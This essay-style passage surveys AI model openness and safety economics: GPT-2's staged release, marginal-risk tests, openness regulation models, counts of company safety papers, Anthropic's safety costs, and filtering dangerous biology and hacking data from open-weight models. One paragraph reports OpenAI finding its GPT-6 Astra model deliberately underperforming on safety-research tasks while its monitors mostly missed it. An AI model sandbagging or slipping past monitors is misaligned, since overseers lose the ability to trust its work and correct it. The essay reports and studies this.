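Who falls into this zone depends on what the developer releases. A new insight helps expert teams that could almost have reached it themselves. Code is most useful to less skilled people, since experts could write their own code from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train the model.

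Defenders, too, benefit from knowledge only if it is new to them and they can use it. They learn nothing new from a warning about the single obvious way to misuse a technology. To use new knowledge, they need a feasible fix, people to work on it, and a way to get it to everyone at risk.

| Published knowledge | Does a fix exist? | Can the fix reach everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually, often within weeks | Yes, through automatic updates |
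| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only replacing the master-key system | Slowly and expensively, one building at a time |
| How to make a new virus | Sometimes not: HIV had no vaccine in 2020 | Not until someone develops one |
| How to imitate a person's voice | Partly, by detecting fakes | With difficulty, since people recognise each other by voice |

Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's maker time to prepare a patch, because attackers may well discover the same flaw and the patch closes it completely (first row). By contrast, someone who learns how to make a biological virus may learn nothing about how to stop it, and the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone design a bunker.

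Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often be harder to fix than a software flaw, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which is too useful to give up. A detector might catch the fake, but running one on everyone's calls would require surveillance and produce false alarms. Detection can also make the remaining fakes harder to catch. When the makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, filtered its output through a detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect. When the defender is a large technology company, it could often have made the discovery without the publication.

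They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. At the time, the main worry was fake text and speech. AI can now also find software flaws, which ordinary patches can fix, but Anthropic's partners learned that repairs can lag behind discoveries.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019 was a test case for these arguments. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 8 million web pages. It could write several coherent paragraphs, and on familiar subjects about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published a paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".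 OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it wanted to limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion.

OpenAI released larger versions over the next nine months. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of these versions.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the released version | Credibility out of 10 |
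|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Other partners had meanwhile studied how the model could be misused. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which it considered too unreliable to use alone. For example, if such a detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human writing, and one post in a hundred came from the model, only 16 per cent of the flagged posts would be the model's.

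In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported little sign of misuse. On the online forums they monitored, some people discussed misuse, mostly with limited technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by May. They cautioned that they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing. The lack of visible misuse also does not show that the delay worked, because the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing.

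Students at two universities replicated the model. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his replica but decided against it after talking to other researchers. At Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released theirs in August, six months after the announcement and about three months before OpenAI released the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. Their reconstruction of the training data was still being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

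Persuasion worked on one replicator, but it needed to work on all of them. Solaiman and colleagues also wrote that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far other replication efforts had got, and that before the announcement it had not known how soon other laboratories would build something similar. OpenAI therefore knew least about the factor that mattered most, which was whether attackers would have the knowledge anyway.

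Much of the criticism of OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 used arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe described how the makers of rival models argued that attackers could easily build their own, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy offered poor protection. Richard Socher of Salesforce first criticised the delay by saying that such models were not dangerous. When Salesforce later released its own model, he accepted that there were dangers and said they made openness more important. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) also used security terms to argue for release. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can exploit before the developer has a fix.

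Gokaslan compared OpenAI's months of delay with the one-month delay common for software flaws. The comparison is weak because a month is reasonable when a software company needs about that long to write a patch, and no one was working on a similar fix for readers' trust in text. For the same reason, OpenAI could not point to anything that would be ready after nine months.

EFF, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had published a list of general risks but no rigorous assessment of them, which left independent researchers unable to study the problem. OpenAI's later partnerships partly addressed this complaint. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the original decision to withhold the full model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that developers had to consider how people might misuse their models.

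Jack Clark, who had worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, revisited the decision in 2024, when anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his comparison with financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to predict when. Clark now saw a big problem with using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

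Others wanted to keep staged release but change how it worked. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they reported something unflattering. Leaks are another difficulty. Solaiman noted that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after the hosted version came out and before their planned release. The term "staged release" has also become vaguer since 2019, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Staged release* complains.

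### Marginal risk and the sum of small steps

Much of the dispute over GPT-2 was about whether it added anything to what a spammer could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) turned this question into a six-step test of marginal risk relative to existing tools or closed models, and applied it to two examples.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Fake intimate images of real people |
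|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat | Hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups, targeting acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Risk without open models | Attackers already had automated tools | Photo editing and face-swapping; one chat bot produced over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms that remove known images |
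| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Several real cases; non-experts could now target specific people |
| 5. Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same tools | Hard, since many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools, and the balance does not shift much | People will go on misusing models already released |
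| Judgement in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The test separates problems that people often treat as one. No open model can be recalled, but that matters much more for fake images, against which victims have almost no defence, than for a tool that defenders can use equally well. The test also shows where to intervene. Stopping the spread of general image models was no longer feasible, but platforms could still crack down on versions tailored to make intimate images.

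Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they noted that this did not make the studies wrong. A gap in the evidence does not show that the risk is low, and because a developer cannot take weights back, it matters a lot who has to supply the proof. The judgement on software flaws has also become dated as models have improved, so the sixth step's assumption about a stable balance needs rechecking for each stronger open model.

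Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the test is not a complete guide to releasing a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

Another objection is that the effects of many small releases can add up. If each of twelve releases increased the number of people able to carry out some attack by 10 per cent, each would look minor compared with the one before, but together they would more than triple the number. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected the excuses that a paper adds little to what is already public or that someone else would soon publish it. They thought researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

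The additions may not accumulate in full, because defences can improve between releases, as the fifth step of the test allows. The right comparison also depends on who is deciding. The developer of the twelfth model cannot undo the eleven before it, so it controls only the last 10 per cent. A regulator, or a field agreeing on a norm, can influence the whole series and should compare the end with the beginning. It could, for example, fix the baseline at what people could do in a particular year, so that the baseline does not move with every release.

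### Why companies open and close their models

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a developer sells access to a foundation model and a customer adapts it for its own product. The developer chooses a fee and a level of openness, η. Greater openness, such as better documentation or downloadable weights, lowers the cost of adaptation, so reaching quality Q costs the customer cQ²/(1 + η), where c is a constant.

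A rival model arrives in the second period. The customer can reuse some of what the first developer published, so openness makes switching easier. But the customer has also learned how to work with the first model, and in the basic version that experience is useless with the rival's. The customer stays with the first developer if kQ is at least η, where k measures the value of the customer's experience and Q is the quality it reached in the first period.

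The table applies their formulas to one of their sets of values. The customer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, openness can range from 0 to 1.5, and c is 1.

| Value of experience, k | Developer's strategy | First fee | First openness | First quality, Q | Customer later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | "Harvest" | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | Leaves |
| 0.20 | "Defend" | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Stays |
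| 0.26 | "Dominate" | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Stays |

When experience is worth little, keeping the customer would cost too much, so the developer opens the model fully, charges a high fee while it can and lets the customer go. When experience is worth more, the developer restricts openness so that the customer cannot easily switch to the rival. When it is worth more still, the developer charges a low fee, which encourages so much use that the customer stays even though the model is fairly open.

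In this model, a developer opens up to attract users and closes to deny its rival a benefit, but never opens up to damage a rival. Real companies also have motives outside the model, such as selling related services. For example, Alibaba releases the weights of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them. Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in 2026 without releasing its weights. Such changes are consistent with treating openness as a business decision, but they do not show which strategy a company was following.

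A rule that requires full openness can lower total welfare. At k = 0.26, the developer can no longer keep the customer under such a rule, so it has no reason to offer the low fee. The fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the quality of the customer's product in the first period drops from 5.4 to 3.1. The second period goes better than without the rule, but total welfare still falls by about 3 per cent. Xu and colleagues call this the openness trap. With these values, it appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range they study. At 0.20 or 0.25, the same rule raises welfare. The trap can also disappear if customers can take some of their experience to a new model.

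Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study a milder rule. A developer has to pay a penalty unless its model meets a regulator's definition of open. This resembles the European Union's AI Act, which exempts some open-source models from certain duties. To change the behaviour of a developer that would otherwise stay closed, the penalty has to exceed

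θ × [α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁]

where θ is the openness that the rule demands, α₀ is the model's performance and α₁ its performance after a customer has improved it. The developer's share of the revenue is δ, its gain in reputation from openness is ε, and here c is the cost of hosting the model.

If the penalty is smaller than this, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, which leaves both companies worse off. If the penalty and the required openness are both very high, the developer may withdraw from the market. But a moderate rule can leave both companies better off when the original model is weak, because openness lets the customer make improvements that raise the revenue the two companies share.

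Both models leave out the harm that criminals could do with an open AI model, so "welfare" means only the gains to companies and their users. In the formula of Qiu and colleagues, the penalty needed to make a company open its model rises with the model's performance, so a single fixed penalty would tend to open the weaker models and leave the strongest closed. That would suit a regulator worried about the misuse of dangerous capabilities, but not one that wanted to stop a few companies from controlling the best AI.

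## What companies spend on, publish and give up for safety

If the economic models are right, companies pay for safety work that their customers notice and neglect work that mainly protects everyone else. Published papers can roughly test this because they show which subjects companies choose, but they are a much worse guide to how much companies spend. The few cases where a company gave up sales for safety are stronger evidence, provided one can tell whether it earned the money back.

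### The subjects companies choose

Delaney and colleagues counted the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand, and a public archive for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the subject that fitted it best.

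| Subject | What the work involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training models on people's judgements of their answers | 31 |
| Interpretability | Working out what a model computes from its internal numbers | 19 |
| Robustness | Keeping behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measuring and reducing it | 3 |
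| Honesty | Getting models to report what they believe | 3 |
| Safety by design | Building systems with, for example, formal proofs of how they behave | 2 |
| Unlearning | Making a model worse at chosen dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms | Building small examples of deception on which to test remedies | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reducing risks from AI systems that interact | 0 |
| Control | Limiting the harm a model could do even if it had bad aims | 0 |

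Human feedback accounts for 39 per cent of the papers and is the subject that most directly improves a product. Even in this area, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods that work now over slower ideas such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge. They expected incentives to stay weak for model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, which had three papers in total.

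Commercial incentives explain interpretability less well. Customers rarely see this research, yet it had the second-largest share of papers, at 24 per cent. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues thought its values and history might explain this better than any general corporate incentive. Without those 12 papers, interpretability's share would drop to about 10 per cent, so one company's preferences can change the results for the whole industry.

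*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a larger count by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, covers five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 on generative AI. They credited each institution according to its share of a paper's authors, so a company with two of four authors gets half a paper. On that basis, 16 per cent of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'.

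Strauss and colleagues concluded that companies concentrate on training and testing models before release and neglect what happens afterwards. Only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. But only 6 per cent of university papers did, and universities have no product to protect. The university figure may be low partly because companies keep the records of how people use their models, so outsiders cannot study that use. Strauss and colleagues also blame the belief that the greatest danger lies in the model itself and its possible autonomy. That belief is hardly a commercial motive, and the counts don't show how much of the neglect is due to it and how much to profit.

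The economic prediction fits the individual subjects better than it fits the total. The rates below are the study's keyword counts divided by its totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

| Subject of the paper | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
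| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 5 | 4 |

Companies wrote about errors that annoy paying customers at twice the rate universities did, but about misinformation, which mostly hurts third parties, at about a third of the universities' rate. Medicine doesn't fit this pattern, since hospitals are customers too, although many universities have medical schools with their own reasons to study it. All of these counts are small, with the top left figure representing 24 papers and the one below it eight.

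*Whose Safety?* (2026) provides newer figures on a different question, the share of papers about safety by year and by conference. It examines 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Its totals also show why raw counts can mislead. The dataset includes 1,898 papers from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025, so a company could have doubled its safety papers there over that period and still accounted for a smaller share of the conference's papers.

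Paper and citation counts don't measure how much companies spend on research or what effect it has. Strauss and colleagues counted 969 papers on generative AI from Google DeepMind and 64 from OpenAI, but that doesn't mean Google DeepMind spent fifteen times as much. A theoretical paper may cost little more than a salary, while one that involves retraining a large model may need millions of dollars of computing. Citations are not much better. They don't show whether research made anyone safer, and one paper can change a company's total substantially. The data left out an OpenAI paper on human feedback with 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's total by 73 per cent.

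### Safety scores that rise with capability

Even a perfect count of the research would not show how much of it companies would have paid for anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) came close to measuring this in *Safetywashing*, where they examined whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. The title refers to presenting an advance in capability as an advance in safety.

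The researchers began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. Meta's Llama-3 70B, for example, got 4.58, and a very small Qwen model got −7.56.

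They then ranked the models twice, by capabilities score and by score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. When there are no ties, it equals

1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the five most capable models, in order, rank first, third, second, fourth and fifth on safety. The correlation is 90 per cent. If they rank third, first, fifth, second and fourth, it is 30 per cent.

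Two of the benchmarks measure alignment with human preferences. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and in Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

Ren and colleagues classed correlations below 40 per cent as low. The general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so MT-Bench was more closely correlated with capability than those tests were with each other. A company that trained a bigger model for purely commercial reasons could also expect a better alignment score, so a better score is poor evidence of extra safety work.

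The work may still be useful. A more capable model may cause fewer accidents, and a technique that made every model safer by the same amount would leave the rankings, and therefore the correlation, unchanged. The 62 per cent correlation for Chatbot Arena also means that one ranking accounts for only about 39 per cent of the variation in the other.

Customers may still pay for a safety gain that shows a low correlation. A bank, for example, might pay well for a chatbot that resists attempts to trick it, whether or not bigger models are better at resisting. The test therefore identifies only the safety gains that come with scale, which are only some of the gains that companies have a commercial reason to seek. Its results are also dated, because the models are from 2024 or earlier.

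### Tighter rules on publication

In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and a review in which authors often had to persuade several colleagues. One of them said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said it still published hundreds of papers a year and did not block work on security flaws.

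The publication counts give both sides some support. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind. But over the whole period, Google DeepMind published more than any of the six universities. Competition is one likely cause of the laboratory's decline in publishing, and another is that it had taken on Google's Gemini models and had a product to build.

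The embargo's effect on safety depends on what it covers. Holding back a new training method protects the leader's head start, which by Bostrom's argument could leave more time for safety work late in a race. Holding back a paper about a model's faults deprives the company of outside criticism, and it benefits safety only if the paper would help attackers.

Companies do publish some results that embarrass them. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16 per cent on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause. Publishing this counts in OpenAI's favour, but outsiders cannot know how many similar results OpenAI and other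 companies have left unpublished.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Share offerings are a better place to look for costs because a company can face legal action for hiding a material one from investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company's listing, describes it as a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. These arrangements allow the company to give up profit for safety but don't specify how much.

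The filing describes one concrete sacrifice. Anthropic delayed the main training run of a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also told investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. A month is a long delay in this industry. But the weights are among the company's most valuable property, so it would have reason to protect them even if it cared only about its own interests.

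Spending on computing would be a more direct measure if anyone could separate out the share for safety. Gan reports that, according to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its computing expenditure went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include safety research and the much larger work of building stronger models. The 5 per cent for safety in Gan's own model is an assumption. OpenAI once promised safety research 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured, and Yoshua Bengio and others called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Such figures are difficult to check even with access to the machines, because the same experiment can serve both safety and capability.

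Anthropic could afford to delay launches. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day postponement before approving any launch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's cash before the offering at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Even if a 90-day delay wiped out a full quarter's revenue, that cash would cover the loss more than seven times over. The actual loss would be much smaller because older models would stay on sale. Anthropic could not delay indefinitely, however, because it has roughly $800 billion of computing commitments to meet over the coming years.

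Falling behind is probably the greater deterrent. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the AI companies, thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and took it to mean that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. In September, soon after its chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to three people cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026).

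Investors do not always punish caution. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose when it paused the release in late November. Shareholders may have welcomed the restraint, or they may have taken the pause as a sign that the model was very strong. A single movement in the price of a newly listed share is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

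### Refusing the Pentagon

In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had rejected a condition allowing the military to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment, and that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

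The contract itself was a minor loss. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, about 1 per cent of what the company took in during the third quarter of 2026. The federal ban and the designation threatened much larger losses. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

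It is unclear whether a better reputation elsewhere made up for this, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have sold if it had accepted the terms. Revenue grew by 45 per cent between the second and third quarters, so the refusal plainly did not cripple the business. But demand for AI was rising anyway, and Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's weak quarter relative to its rivals mainly to the quality of its models. Anthropic may have gained customers and recruits who admired the refusal while losing others who feared trouble with the government.

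Anthropic's decision to keep fighting the ban is stronger evidence of its motives than its first refusal. In February, it may not have expected such a harsh response and may have thought it was risking only a modest contract. By October, it had been under the ban for eight months and was still fighting in court. A company that had objected only for publicity would have had good reason to settle by then. However, the episode concerns limits on how a customer uses a model, so it is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would spend on, say, research into power-seeking.

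### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic also gave up sales in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The larger cost was the revenue it lost by not selling access to everyone else, for which there is no public figure.

Several things made this cost smaller than it looks. Anthropic tells investors that demand for its computing has historically exceeded its capacity, as Gan notes, so it could use the machines that would have run Mythos Preview for the public to serve other paying customers. The partners included some of the largest technology companies, which got used to working with the model and could keep paying for it after the credits ran out. Announcing that a model is too dangerous for general sale is also effective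 advertising.

Unlike the Pentagon refusal, the restriction also mostly delayed revenue rather than giving it up, because Anthropic could still sell the model, or a successor, to the public later. The main risk was that a rival would reach those customers first. Since Anthropic expected rivals to catch up within a year, it risked at most a short period of unusually profitable sales.

It is unknown whether the company came out ahead. Reputation and later sales could plausibly have made up for everything it gave up, in which case the release served both profit and safety. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants companies to repeat it, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if a restriction had to last for years.

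### The case for and against safety start-ups

Some founders have tried to make safety their business. A start-up can sell testing, monitoring or interpretability tools to the large developers and the firms that use their models. Suppose a tool costs $10 million to build and is worth $2 million to each of eight developers. None of them would build it alone, but a start-up that charges each of them $1.5 million collects $12 million and makes a profit. This partly solves the free-rider problem.

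A start-up can't earn enough from a safety tool when most of the benefit goes to the public. If a tool that lowers the risk of a catastrophe is worth only $200,000 to each developer, the start-up can collect at most $1.6 million, however much everyone else would gain. Most of the subjects with the fewest papers in the count by Delaney and colleagues would have this problem. Delaney and colleagues expected work on those subjects to progress slowly without money from governments, charities or universities. A start-up that takes investment to work on one of them will be under pressure to move towards something it can sell.

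Delaney and colleagues compared outside testers to the accountants who audit company finances, and saw value in a check that the developer does not run itself. But the developer chooses and pays the tester, and may prefer one whose tests are easy to pass. Some auditors have been too lenient for much the same reason.

A start-up can instead build leading models itself and try to be more careful than its rivals, as Anthropic set out to do in 2021. It can then study the most capable systems directly, pay researchers well, and refuse terms that another company would accept. The objection is that it becomes another competitor in the race and needs ever more revenue to keep competing. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as presenting a core business plan of using AI to build better AI, with the claim that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024,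 hoped to avoid this pressure by selling nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so it depends on very patient investors.

An extra competitor adds less risk when the field is already crowded. In the simple race worked through earlier, going from two firms to three raises the risk of disaster by five percentage points, while going from four to five raises it by just over one. A careful newcomer to a crowded field therefore has less harm to offset through better safety methods or a good example that others follow. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the newcomer does offset that harm, because the harm comes from speeding up rivals, who would deny that they were responding to anyone.

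## Experiments on open weights and public text

A company cannot recall or repair a model after releasing its weights, so any protection has to be part of the model itself. But people with the weights can remove safeguards that the developer added late in training. Researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start, and have tested how much a model without working safeguards helps its users.

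### Filtering dangerous biology out of training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on unfiltered data, and for the others they first removed biology documents that might help someone build a weapon.

The filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list the team compiled from about 24,000 documents on dangerous topics. The strict version removed every flagged document, or 8.4 per cent of the main training set. A milder version passed flagged documents from the last stage of training to a small classifier, which assessed their content and kept nearly half of them. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

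Always picking the longest answer on the standard four-option test of this knowledge scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

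The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training. Earlier safeguards of that kind had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

Retraining for 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The benchmark and its documents cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. Filtering should therefore hinder amateurs much more than a state laboratory that already has the documents.

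Filtering also fails if someone supplies the information at the time of use. The team wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could still read and apply facts they had not learned. A filtered model with a search tool could do the same. One safeguard added after training stopped models from using the supplied passages, so the two methods work better together. However, no defence held against every combination of attacks that the team tried. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a document can also read it without a model's help. This is less reassuring when the document is hard for an amateur to understand.

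The models were small and could not hold a conversation, and the tests covered facts, not laboratory skill. The finding of no visible loss also applies mainly to subjects outside biology. The filter may well have removed material that a vaccine researcher would find useful.

Later work suggests that data filtering may still work in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applied it to models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse only at viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering by suppressing a subject during training. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Restoring that knowledge to a 1-billion-parameter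 model took over 20 times as much further training as after filtering alone.

Removing only part of the data seems to achieve much less. OpenAI cut several sets of biology data by about half when it trained gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had no such cut, and found little difference in biology (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). One plausible reason is that a fact that appears in a hundred documents still appears in about fifty after such a cut.

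Filtering also requires knowing which training content to remove. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, but adds that researchers have not established which training content produces which capabilities. Facts about a particular virus come from a fairly small set of documents, but hacking skill is harder to isolate because it develops from ordinary programming.

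### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried to remove some hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model about 400 times as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*. It announced the model in October 2026 and released the weights in November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

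Moonshot did not intend to teach the model to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed the skill growing during the later stages of training and traced it to security-related text and security tasks on which the model practised. It removed both and kept the general programming material. The cuts applied only to those later stages, so the model presumably kept whatever it had learned about security earlier.

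Moonshot then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
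| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the new model had gained over the old one, or about a sixth. How much this matters depends on the attacker. An attacker who needs to exploit one particular flaw fails twice as often, 19 per cent of the time instead of 9.5. The cuts make little difference if any of three flaws would do. Assuming the chances are independent, at least one attempt succeeds 99.3 per cent of the time with the released model and 99.9 per cent without the cuts. The test may also understate the difference because the uncut model already scored near the top of the scale, and harder tasks might separate the two versions more.

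The comparison with DeepSeek is more favourable to Moonshot. K3.1 Pro scored lower than a strong open model that attackers could already use, but would have scored higher without the cuts. This matters somewhat on the marginal-risk test, even though 81 per cent is a high score.

One company's own benchmark is not enough to establish how capable a model is. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the released model matched a leading closed model from June 2026 on three simulated computer networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before, although neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Moonshot can say that it did not extend the overall frontier of capability, since closed models had already reached that level. However, attackers who download the weights do not have to get past a developer's monitoring,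 as they would with a closed model.

Moonshot's figures are also for the model as released, not after someone else has trained it further. The results from *Deep Ignorance* don't automatically apply to Moonshot's model, because that team filtered the data from the start, while Moonshot removed data at a late stage.

The cuts don't seem to have hurt Moonshot much commercially. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent. Customers pay for coding, and few besides some defenders would miss the ability to write working attacks. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention, but those organisations lose the same 9.5 points.

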